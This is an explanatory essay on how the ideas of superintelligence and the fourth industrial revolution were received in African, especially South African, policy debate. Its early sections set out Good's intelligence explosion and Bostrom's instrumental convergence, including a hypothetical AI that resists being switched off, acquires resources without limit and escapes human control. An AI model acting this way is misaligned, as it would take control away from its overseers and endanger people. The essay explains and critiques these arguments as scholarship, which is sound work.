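# Superintelligence and the Fourth Industrial Revolution: How the Idea Has Been Received in Africa and the Global South

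## What do "superintelligence" and "fourth industrial revolution" mean, and how do the two ideas differ?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, most often a machine, far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed it since the mid-twentieth century, and some of them think it could end human history. The fourth industrial revolution is a newer idea and comes from economic policy. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, popularised the term in 2016 to describe the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), and the upheaval he expected in every economy.

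The two ideas have separate origins and imply different government policies, but they were introduced together in much of the African debate. The South African engineer Tshilidzi Marwala, for example, has written about both. To understand African responses to superintelligence, readers need to know what each idea claims and which claims are disputed.

"Global South" is a loose political name for the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. It does not follow the equator, since it includes India, which lies to the north, and excludes Australia, which lies to the south. People disagree about whether China belongs. The term is used mainly to mark unequal wealth and power between states, which makes it useful in arguments about who controls a technology. It is a poor guide to opinion because it groups together countries as different as Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia.

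### A machine that designs machines

Before "superintelligence" became the usual term, the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early, which now sounds odd coming from a founder of this debate.

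The usual definition of superintelligence today comes from Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, counting social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science. It could run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

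Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar: AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable human. People often run the two terms together. What connects them is an argument of Good's, which the philosopher David Chalmers later laid out as premises so that a doubter could see exactly what to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

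1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

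Good's reasoning supports the third step. Suppose people build a machine slightly better than they are at designing machines. It can design a better machine than people could, and therefore one better than itself, since people designed it. That successor, a better designer still, can do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the machine that starts it "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers's quotation omits the end of Good's sentence, which appears in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* and adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. The worry about control is older than Good's argument. Muehlhauser (2012) recounts that Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

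Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". If computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. Physical limits rule this out, as Chalmers says, though human thought is probably nowhere near those limits. A machine could get faster without getting any smarter, so neither explosion implies the other.

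The argument is logically valid, so a doubter has to reject a premise. One could deny that intelligence is a single thing that comes in comparable amounts. Chalmers provisionally assumes that it is, and accepts that "AI+" and "AI++" would otherwise mean nothing. One could also deny that a machine could ever match the brain, as the philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus did in different ways. John Searle objects instead that a machine might copy everything we do and still have no mind. Chalmers answers Searle by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system that produces superintelligent results will change the world whether or not it has a mind.

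The repeating step has a further gap. On its own, Good's reasoning doesn't establish how much each machine improves on the last, so it doesn't show whether intelligence would keep growing or level off. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, growth has no ceiling. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began.

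Good's argument also doesn't include a date for the explosion. Good himself expected his machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 of a singularity, another name for the explosion, by 2021. Both dates have passed. Bostrom's 1998 forecast of superhuman AI in the first third of this century is still open in late 2026. He based it on estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second and that supercomputers would reach that range between 2004 and 2024. Chalmers distrusted such calculations because he thought the obstacle was software, and he said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. That was more than ten years before ChatGPT, so his remark that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms is no guide to the present. Because Good's mechanism doesn't depend on a date, a missed forecast counts more against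 the forecaster's method than against the mechanism. Specialists still have not settled the matter. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They place the question of human control at the forefront of public debate and call the plausibility of losing it highly contested.

### Danger without malice

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the existential-risk narrative, advanced AI that escapes human control is a leading threat of this kind. The mechanism usually proposed is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend.

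The argument that superintelligence could endanger people is based on an AI's indifference, rather than the hatred that films have taught audiences to expect from machines. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave its version the heading "Indifference, Not Malice." It argued that people need scarce resources to live, and that an AI might use those resources for something else.

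*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned the point into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom or kindness, so a highly intelligent machine might have no goal except calculating the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists survival, protection of their final goals from change, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

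A machine built to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible would have a reason to acquire matter and energy without limit, because more computers mean more decimals. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since that would end the calculation. The argument does not assume that the machine has feelings, such as a grudge against people. People are a possible threat to the calculation, and their bodies are material that the machine could use. A modest goal may not help much, because a machine given the task of making 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

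Bostrom claimed less than many readers suppose. His orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and it gives little indication of which ones engineers will build. He allowed that designers might succeed in giving a superintelligence humane goals, though he thought a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi would probably be easier to make. His most drastic scenario also assumes an agent with no serious rival, and he conceded that an agent's reasons for grabbing resources are much harder to work out when several agents have similar power. A philosopher who believes that moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them might reject orthogonality altogether. Bostrom's answer is that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral truths. That seems right as a claim about what is possible, but it does not establish how likely such a machine is, and the political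 argument is mostly about likelihood.

Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the papers they read tie loss of control to sentience, self-awareness or moral feeling in the machine. Critics can fairly call those papers speculative, but that criticism does not answer Bostrom, whose argument never relied on machine consciousness.

### A wave of technologies

Schwab's idea reached the public in a very different setting. The World Economic Forum's press release *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (15 January 2016) announced his book ahead of the Forum's annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, which had the theme "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution". The release begins with mobile supercomputing and intelligent robots.

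In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Schwab argues that this revolution builds on the digital one but differs from all earlier revolutions in scale, scope and complexity. In his account, it combines many technologies, fuses the physical, digital and biological worlds, and transforms whole systems within and across countries. He says it changes what people do, how they do it and "who" we are.

An article about Africa in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, gives the usual count of industrial revolutions. The first ran from 1760 to 1840 and is symbolised by the steam engine. Mass production marked the second, from the late nineteenth century, and mainframe computers and semiconductors marked the third, from the 1960s. The fourth is the combined effect of AI, robots, 3D printing, remote sensing, networked devices and other technologies. Schwab says it builds on the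 third, digital revolution, so a sceptic may fairly ask why it counts as a separate one.

AI is one item on this list, and a tool like the others. The World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution, by Klaus Schwab*, a short presentation of the book, describes all the new technologies as "first and foremost tools made by people for people". The Conversation article mentions driverless cars and vertical farms, then says that machines, with human help, "will soon be smarter than us", and moves on to the steam engine in the next sentence. Good or Bostrom would have made that remark the main subject of the article.

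### To stop it or to catch it

For Good and his successors, a machine cleverer than people is a break in history. Whatever comes afterwards is not one more stage of industry, and there may be no chance to correct a mistake. The decisive act takes place wherever somebody builds the machine, and a country with no AI laboratory at all shares the outcome. If the danger is real, the natural responses are to prevent the machine, to delay it, or to find out first how to keep it safe. (Good himself drew the opposite lesson and wanted it soon, so belief in superintelligence does not by itself make anyone cautious.)

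The fourth industrial revolution is the latest in a series of technological changes that some countries benefited from and others missed. On this view, the main danger is adopting the new technology too late. The Conversation article points out that many Africans have yet to enjoy the benefits of the second revolution, especially electricity, and proposes that renewable power and small smart grids could supply remote homes without a central network. Development writers call this leapfrogging, which means skipping a stage by adopting a newer technology. The article also describes risks. Nearly 500,000 people worked in South African mining at the time of writing, and a large proportion of them might lose their jobs to driverless trucks and robots. New technology could also widen the gap between rich and poor, both within and between countries. The article still advises adopting early, because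 moving first brings serious advantages and governments without a clear strategy "risk being left behind".

Moving fast is therefore prudent if one thinks in terms of the fourth industrial revolution, but possibly fatal if one thinks in terms of superintelligence. The two ideas do not strictly contradict each other. A government could buy diagnostic software for its clinics this year and also want the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to slow down, since the two policies concern different systems and mostly different countries. But an official who has spent years hearing that hesitation leads to poverty may well take a call for a pause as a request that their country stay poor.

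The two ideas are alike in one respect. Schwab and Bostrom both tell their readers that an enormous change is coming and that the sensible question is how to respond to it.

### Three framings in Western debate

Western arguments about AI generally share this sense that something is coming. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev sort these arguments into three camps and compare one manifesto from each on the future it describes, the social order it favours, the role of science, and how much room it leaves for human choice. A problem statement by MIRI represents the existential risk camp, the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents acceleration, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents criticism centred on present harm.

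In the starkest text, MIRI predicts that a misaligned superintelligence would disempower and wipe out humanity, on purpose or as a side effect, and calls for a global "off switch". This camp's best-known document is much milder. It is a statement from May 2023 in which the Center for AI Safety, a group in San Francisco, urged world leaders to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It followed an open letter from another American group, the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month halt to the training of AI systems. Bareis and colleagues name the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the notable signatories, together with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the warning to the European Parliament.

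Andreessen dismisses all of this. He writes that more technology can solve any material problem, and he trusts markets to spread the gains. In his view, regulators and worriers stand in the way, and he often uses the word "Luddite". DAIR starts with the people AI systems already affect. Its researchers want affected communities to help set the questions, to be paid for taking part, and to be able to refuse a harmful system even if it would work. MIRI and DAIR disagree about which harms come first, so they mean different things by "AI safety", the work of preventing serious harm from AI.

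One of the angriest essays of this last kind is *The Politics Of Superintelligence* by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork. It traces the idea from Cold War strategists through Good to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and on to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. O'Sullivan concludes that the prophecy is "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that companies that warn of catastrophe while building the technology get to present themselves as the only people fit to prevent it. Meanwhile, handheld devices direct the movements of warehouse workers, and content moderators, most of them in the Global South, look at the worst material on the internet for low pay. He grants that the theorists sharpened questions about control that later proved useful. Whether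 talk of extinction really draws attention away from such workers is disputed. The essay is limited as a reply to Bostrom, though, because who funds an argument and who profits from it cannot show that a premise is false. O'Sullivan more or less says so himself, since his concern is who decides about AI, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise all three camps for treating the future as fixed unless their own remedy is adopted, whether that is a global halt, a free market or resistance from below. They argue that this leaves little room for more ordinary and experimental kinds of regulation. The criticism fits Andreessen best, since he dismisses every alternative to the market. It fits DAIR less well, because Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say that DAIR regards AI as something people can reshape or reject. The claim that "this will happen unless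 we prevent it" is also not quite fatalism, and Chalmers had already included deliberate prevention among his defeaters. The evidence is thin too, with only one text for each camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call it a snapshot.

All three texts are American, and the idea of a fourth industrial revolution doesn't clearly fit with any of them. A minister who uses Schwab's terms shares Andreessen's fear of stagnation and much of DAIR's concern about inequality. Such a minister also expects the state to lead, and need not have an opinion about extinction.

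## How did superintelligence enter African debate through the fourth industrial revolution?

The fullest evidence of how superintelligence became linked to the fourth industrial revolution (4IR) comes from South Africa, where Tshilidzi Marwala wrote about both. Marwala, an engineer who specialises in AI, was head of the University of Johannesburg and deputy chair of the commission that planned the country's response to the 4IR. In the same years, he wrote in newspapers about what might happen if machines became cleverer than people. He presented machines that "become superhuman" and the "singularity" as part of the revolution, so his readers first encountered superintelligence as a question about jobs and skills.

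### A commission to catch the revolution

President Cyril Ramaphosa announced a "Digital Industrial Revolution Commission" in his 2018 State of the Nation Address. His office and the telecommunications department then renamed it the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, matching Schwab's phrase. According to the Department of Telecommunications and Postal Services' *Invitation to Nominate Candidates for the Presidential Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), the Commission was to draw up a national strategy to make South Africa a leading country in the 4IR. Its ten tasks ranged from competitiveness in farming, mining and finance to skills, infrastructure and the digital divide, but none concerned danger from AI itself.

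The department also took some of its facts from the World Economic Forum. Its officials relied on a Forum ranking of 100 countries by their readiness for new kinds of production, in which 25 countries counted as "leading" and South Africa as "nascent", meaning that its production base was limited and its future at risk. They found some hope in the label, because a nascent country has fewer old factories to protect and might leapfrog the others. (Their list of South Africa's comparative advantages begins, oddly, with the fall of manufacturing to 12% of GDP.)

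Ramaphosa chaired the Commission, with Marwala as his deputy, according to The Presidency's *President appoints Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution*. Its members included trade unionists, social scientists and people from technology start-ups. Brookings' *A national strategy for harnessing the fourth industrial revolution* makes the government's case in the first person and treats AI as a model for the state, arguing that the state should be as "adaptive and responsive" as self-learning software. The commissioners began work in May 2019, and Ramaphosa received their report on 6 August 2020, according to The Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020).

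The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) amended the definition of the 4IR to make it "human-centric". In its version, people use smart, connected physical and biological systems to reshape society, the economy and politics, whereas in Good's and Bostrom's arguments the machine itself acts.

The commissioners do not mention AGI or superintelligence when they define the revolution, tell its history, compare foreign strategies or state their vision. They list AI alongside robotics, 3D printing and advanced materials. Their discussion of work comes closest to a larger question. They expect income to depend less on work over time, so South Africans will have to decide whether people should work at all. For that reason, they say, the 4IR also brings "a new concept of human life and identity".

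They envision a competitive and inclusive economy in which people use the 4IR to move the country forward "instead of falling behind". Marwala describes the same vision without that phrase in his foreword for the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (2020), but he expresses the fear of falling behind in much of his other writing.

### Workers whom nobody needs

Marwala had already claimed, in *The fourth industrial revolution and the prospect of human irrelevance*, which the Sunday Times published on 23 December 2018, that the first three industrial revolutions created huge numbers of jobs and that the fourth "will make human beings irrelevant". He was writing about employment, though out of context the phrase could be read as a prediction about superintelligence. He says workers in earlier revolutions formed trade unions to fight exploitation, whereas workers in this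 one face the problem that nobody needs them, and he expects this to damage their sense of who they are.

Marwala's reasoning comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his account, the longer humans have practised a skill, the harder it is to automate. People have been kind to one another for tens of thousands of years but have written for only about 6,000, so he says a machine will learn to write before it learns to be kind. He concludes that white-collar jobs are at more risk than blue-collar ones, and challenges doubters to find a robot that can prune the trees in their garden.

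The prediction about writing has held up well. But Marwala assumes, both in his argument and in his advice to schools, that people will keep some skills that machines lack. He wants schools to teach critical thinking instead of memorising, and he expects the remaining jobs to need empathy and a human touch. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, so a superintelligent machine would leave people no such advantage. The 2018 article therefore describes machines well short of superintelligence.

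A year later, Marwala (2019) used the word "superhuman" in an article for the World Intellectual Property Organization. He observed that machines smarter than people had seemed far-fetched only a decade before. He defined an intelligent machine as one that can analyse information and extract insights "beyond the obvious", and said that such machines become superhuman. This is a low threshold. One of his examples, software from his own university that predicts when an electrical transformer is about to fail, is useful and saves money but performs only a single task.

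Marwala proposes retraining the workforce, with universities and employers planning courses together. Retraining makes sense if a machine is better than a bank clerk only at scoring credit, but not if it is better at everything, because it would then also be better at whatever work the clerk retrained for.

### Gods or Frankensteins

Marwala addressed human survival directly in the Daily Maverick, a South African online newspaper, on 26 November 2020. Marwala (2020), in *Will the Fourth Industrial Revolution deliver us unto the gods*, recalled that IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and that AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, had beaten a human champion at the board game Go in 2016. He called the point at which machines exceed human intelligence the singularity, and asked whether the machines would then "conspire against us and eliminate us from Earth".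 His answer can be set out in steps, though he did not number them:

1. A machine threatens humanity's existence only if it is generally intelligent.
2. Present machines are narrow, which means that each is good at one task and bad at all others.
3. A machine can form an intention to harm people only if it is conscious.
4. Whether machines are conscious, or could become so once enough of them are connected, is an open question.
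5. So the existential threat is minimal for now.

Marwala added that the threat is "still real", which readers who quote only the word "minimal" will miss. If the threat requires both general intelligence and consciousness, the absence of either removes it, so a critic has to answer both points. But Marwala was confident only that machines were narrow and left the question of consciousness open, so his argument depends mainly on their narrowness.

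The premise that AI is good at one task and bad at all others has weakened a great deal. Marwala pointed out that AlphaGo could not drive or make coffee and that Deep Blue could not console a bereaved person. Both remarks were true of those programs, but a single general-purpose model can now write software, translate between languages, answer questions about medicine and law, and hold a conversation with someone in mourning. People still dispute whether such models amount to AGI, and a chatbot without a robot body cannot make coffee, but the premise does not describe these models. Marwala conceded that it applied only to the present when he wrote that the threat is minimal until machines become generally intelligent.

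The claim about consciousness has a different weakness, because "intention" can mean two things. If a machine has an intention whenever it steers towards a goal, a chess program has one, and nobody thinks a chess program must be conscious. If an intention is a felt wish to injure somebody, it may well require consciousness, but a machine can cause harm without that wish. The standard misalignment argument requires only a capable system with the wrong goal, such as Bostrom's machine for calculating pi. It does not depend on machines conspiring, which is what Marwala asked about.

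Marwala's next examples weaken his argument. He went on to say that face recognition works better for people of European descent than for people of African descent, that translation software handles African languages poorly, and that credit-scoring algorithms in South African banks discriminate against the poor because the banks hold more data about the rich. So he already accepted that a program with no mind can seriously harm people without intending to, but he did not apply this to the larger danger he had just called minimal.

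A biased face-recognition system does harm because it works poorly, and more representative data would improve it, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would do harm by pursuing the wrong goal extremely well. Marwala asked for balanced data, standards for testing fairness and robustness, and algorithms that are transparent as well as accurate. Balanced data would do little about the pi machine, but transparency might help a lot, since an overseer who could follow the machine's reasoning would have some chance of noticing the wrong goal in time.

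Earlier in 2020 Emile Ormond, a risk analyst and doctoral candidate, had made the order of these concerns into a principle. His article appeared in The Thinker's *African futures and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), a special issue of a pan-African quarterly. Ormond starts from the warning by Stephen Hawking and other scientists that the creation of AI might be the last great event in human history. He replies that visions of killer robots distort the subtler threats of the present, and that "an existential threat is preceded by an ethical one". From a review of the literature he draws six near-term risks:

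- nobody is clearly accountable for what an AI system does
- the system repeats or deepens social bias
- nobody can see how it reaches its results
- people defer to it and lose their autonomy
- it destroys jobs and widens inequality
- criminals, terrorists or repressive states misuse it

Ormond writes most about bias, using South African examples. In a country with a history of segregation, education, income and area of residence can each indicate race, so an algorithm that isn't given people's race may still sort them by it. He also describes a system that gives a low earner a poor credit score because of their friends' scores.

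"Preceded" refers only to timing, and an earlier risk isn't necessarily a larger one. People may also need to start preparing for the later risk now. Ormond grants that AI may pose substantial long-term risks, so he would probably accept this. The problems he lists are also more closely tied to those risks than he suggests. If nobody is accountable for a system, nobody understands it and everybody defers to it, people are already some way towards losing control of it. A more capable system would make each of these problems worse.

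Much of this debate ran through the University of Johannesburg, which had acquired *The Thinker* in 2019. Marwala sat on the journal's advisory council. Mduduzi Mbiza and Saurabh Sinha, both from the university, report in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: Conceptual paradox or catalyst for achieving the Sustainable Development Goals?* (2023) that the university's council committed more than 500 million rand to the 4IR and related changes over five years. The quantity of South African writing on the subject therefore partly reflects one university's strategy, and is weak evidence of what people believed elsewhere in the country, let alone on the rest of the continent.

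### The singularity as proof of the revolution

In January 2023, after the South African Journal of Science had published an attack on the whole idea of the 4IR, Marwala used the prospect of superhuman intelligence to distinguish the fourth revolution from the third, digital one. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution has arrived*, Marwala (2023) called the fourth an "intelligence revolution", in which people expect machine intelligence to overtake their own. He quoted the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who reports that some theorists think the singularity could come by the middle of the century. "This very possibility", Marwala concluded, "implies that we are in the midst of a new revolution."

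The conclusion doesn't follow, because something that may happen in 2050 cannot show that a revolution was already under way in 2023. Shanahan was also only reporting what some theorists predict. The singularity had led Marwala to ask in the 2020 article whether humanity would survive, but the 2023 reply uses it as evidence that an economic concept is sound and does not discuss survival.

He also pointed to the coronavirus pandemic, which pushed universities and companies online and during which AI helped to track outbreaks and sift data about vaccines. He wrote that national and regional plans for the 4IR showed that governments took the shift seriously. His critic had complained that 4IR talk dominated business, politics and education, but he argued that this dominance was itself a sign of a new industrial revolution. That last argument is the weakest, because an idea can be popular without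 being true.

In December 2023 Marwala, by then Rector of the United Nations University, gave a lecture on South Africa and AI titled *Resistance Is Futile* (Marwala, 2023). He listed lost jobs, bias, threats to privacy, opaque decisions, social isolation and "new and pervasive weaponry" among the dangers. He did not include extinction or superintelligence, although ChatGPT was a year old and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had been public for about six months. His main concern was "the peril of not embracing AI at all" in a country with weak growth and unemployment above 30%.

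Marwala described the choice in engineering terms, as a problem of multi-objective optimisation in which a country wants as much of AI's promise and as little of its peril as possible. A planner can first rule out any policy if another would bring the same promise with less peril. The remaining policies form a Pareto frontier, along which any further gain in promise brings more peril. People then have to use their judgement to choose a point on that frontier.

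This is a reasonable way to think about credit scoring or automation in a bank, where a government that has accepted too much peril can change its mind. It fits an existential risk badly, because nobody could choose another point afterwards. It also assumes the country makes the choice. South Africa can decide how quickly its hospitals adopt diagnostic software, but whoever builds a superintelligence would choose the level of danger for everyone else.

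The lecture also shows how easily 4IR policy could be applied to AI. Marwala went through the Commission's eight recommendations with AI in place of the 4IR, including educating South Africa on AI, establishing a national AI institute, and using AI to reindustrialise the country. He reported that the institute already existed, with the University of Johannesburg as one of its two hosts.

### Old machines, new name

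The attack that Marwala answered in January 2023 came from Ian Moll, an education scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, also in Johannesburg. In *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’*, Moll (2023) examined whether the technologies of the 4IR are new. He searched Google and Google Scholar for "fourth industrial revolution" and listed every technology credited to it in more than 320 websites and some 150 articles. He then traced the history of the most popular ones.

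All of these technologies are old. The first digitally programmed industrial robot started work in 1961, and Frank Rosenblatt built the first artificial neural network that could learn patterns in 1957. In the early 1980s, technicians at Carnegie Mellon University connected a drinks machine to their computers so that they could check for cold drinks from their desks, reputedly creating the first "internet of things". AI, which Moll calls a field of research more than a technology, dates from the 1950s. Moll places all of this in the third industrial revolution. He dismisses the futurist Ray Kurzweil's idea of the singularity as fanciful and close to science fiction.

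Moll makes a strong case that the technologies are not new, but that may not rule out a revolution. Steam engines had pumped water out of British mines for decades before James Watt improved them, and few historians deny the first industrial revolution on that account. Marwala similarly replied that a revolution depends on impact, and that Moll's technological test was too limited. But Moll had deliberately limited this article to technology, having addressed the wider question in *The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Moll, 2021). There he derived tests from the first industrial revolution, including a transformed labour process, a fundamental change in workplace relations and new forms of community, and concluded that there is no fourth one. He answered Marwala and another critic later in 2023, in *Scientific revolution, industrial revolution, technological revolution or revolutionary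 technology?* (Moll, 2023).

Moll's history of technology has little bearing on superintelligence. Slow improvement since the 1950s, without any break with the past, would be enough for Good's argument, as long as it eventually produced a machine that could design better machines. Good was writing in 1965, in the middle of Moll's third revolution. Moll's account of machine learning also stops with the early chatbots of about 2000, and the journal accepted his article in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out.

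Another of Moll's complaints applies much better to superintelligence. His earlier paper, *Debunking the Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, says that 4IR enthusiasts like to list smart-sounding technologies that "make us feel outdated, and leave us in awe of the future". He regards this awe as an ideology, and *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: A New Ideology* examines how it serves the interests of elites around the world. O'Sullivan says much the same about superintelligence. Both arguments are limited in the same way, because the people who gain from a prediction may still be right. Still, Marwala's use of the singularity in 2023 is a clear example of what Moll objects to, since it relies on awe of a future machine to support a present policy.

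### Whose values, and whose machines

Some critics accept that the revolution is real and object to who controls it. Edmund Terem Ugar, a doctoral candidate in philosophy, works at the University of Johannesburg, so Marwala's university housed opponents of the 4IR as well as its advocates. Ugar, in *Reimagining the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Africa*, warns of techno-colonialism. The term often means dependence on foreign technology in a colonial pattern, but Ugar stresses culture: a technology carries the values and worldview of the people who made it into the societies that import it. He therefore wants African governments to reject technologies that contradict African values, and he gives sex robots and lethal autonomous weapons as examples. He also wants developers to draw on indigenous knowledge. (He writes as if the continent shared one set of values, which would be hard to show.)

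Ugar also objects on practical grounds that African leaders have copied and pasted the 4IR from Europe and America without the electricity, roads and schools it requires, which he calls a form of plagiarism. Foreign companies own the designs, and the data that Africans produce on Facebook and Instagram goes to servers in Silicon Valley and China. Automation also removes jobs in countries that badly need them. His example is Standard Bank in South Africa, which closed 91 branches and let almost 1,200 workers go as it moved its business online.

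An essay in The Elephant, a Kenyan online magazine, presents the 4IR as the next stage after colonial rule and neo-colonialism. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, used the term neo-colonialism for the situation of a state that is independent in theory while outsiders direct its economy and therefore its politics. The evidence includes United Nations figures from 2019, according to which the United States and China held 90% of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms and over 75% of the cloud computing market. The essayist also criticizes African elites, arguing that the middle class enjoys almost all the benefits of the new technology while most people in the same countries still struggle to get piped water and electricity.

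Ugar's argument about values matters more as machines become more capable. A machine that plans and acts has goals, and Bostrom worries that its makers will fail to choose them properly. Ugar's concern would remain even if a superintelligence did exactly what its makers wanted, because it would still pursue the aims of a company in California or a government in Beijing.

His remedy does not work for superintelligence. A government can keep lethal robots out of its own army, but it cannot avoid the effects of a superintelligence built abroad. The practical objection about electricity and schools does not apply either, because poor infrastructure affects who benefits from AI but would not protect anyone if a machine escaped control.

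The Elephant's essayist comes closer to the existential-risk debate than any of the other critics. After discussing phones that track their owners and governments that merge their databases, the essayist turns to George Orwell's *1984* and argues that 4IR technologies make "a global dictatorship a much more conceivable possibility". A global dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, so it would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. This could happen without any machine escaping human control, because a few people would hold power over everyone else.

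### The price of coming late

Supporters of the 4IR reply that Africa would lose by staying out, as it has before. The Presidential Commission observed that South Africa is the most industrialised country on the continent, yet "an interrupted history" kept it from the full benefits of earlier revolutions and left most of its people in poverty. Ormond similarly warns that the continent could become a victim of these technologies if its policymakers ignore their ethical challenges.

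Mbiza and Sinha give the most careful version of this reply, because they concede much to the critics. They accept that the label fits badly, since each earlier revolution had a single core technology, and that the World Economic Forum and the West have driven the agenda. But they point out that AI is also advancing independently in China, East Asia and parts of India, so it's hard to call it purely Western. Some South Africans argue that a country with an energy crisis should first finish the third revolution. Mbiza and Sinha answer that energy infrastructure is a long-term investment and that a smart electricity grid costs less to build now than to add later. This argument is good where a government is about to build a grid anyway.

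The historical argument is weaker, because South Africa had mines, railways and factories long before most of the continent, and its rulers still excluded the majority of its people from the wealth. The Commission blames the unequal results on a clash of economic and social value systems, and denies that people lacked ability. This suggests that ownership and political rights mattered at least as much as speed. The commissioners seem to recognise this, since they warn that acceleration without attention to inequality can widen the gap. Marwala's best answer to the critics was to urge South Africans to build 4IR technologies and not just use them, which he did on the day he handed over the report, as IOL's *Fourth industrial revolution presidential commission hands over landmark report to Ramaphosa* reported.

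The argument from lateness is also hard to apply to superintelligence, because a dangerous system would threaten early and late countries alike. If the system were safe, a late country might lose a great deal, depending mostly on whether the owners shared the gains.

Even people who discuss superintelligence directly and take it seriously can reach the same conclusion as advocates of the 4IR, that Africa should adopt AI quickly. According to the South African technology news site ITWeb, Arthur Mutambara, a roboticist and former deputy prime minister of Zimbabwe, describes a global race to build AI that surpasses human intelligence. He says the first country to succeed would gain an "asymmetrical advantage", and he expects robots to take charge of nuclear weapons. He advises Africa to start using AI against poverty and power cuts without delay, and not to let disputes between the great powers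 get in the way.

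## What do African governments say about advanced AI and its dangers?

African governments that speak publicly about AI mostly share Mutambara's view that the continent should adopt it quickly. The dangers they discuss are usually disinformation, biased software, lost jobs and the misuse of personal data. They say much less about the risks of increasingly capable frontier AI. The African Union mentions existential risk only once in its 2024 AI strategy.

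Some governments also still approach AI partly through the 4IR. When the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) came out, six countries had a separate AI strategy. Others, including Kenya, South Africa and Uganda, dealt with AI alongside other new technologies or as part of the 4IR. Rwanda has a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution that helps its government use AI. In April 2026 South Africa's deputy president, Paul Mashatile, discussed the country's draft AI policy at the launch of a 4IR laboratory, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

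### Thirty-five statements, read by hand

For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements about AI that ten states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. The states are Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Morocco and Uganda. They also read the African Union's strategy and the national strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries. They read every document in full and coded it by hand, because the collection was too small and too mixed in genre, length and language to sort by topic with software.

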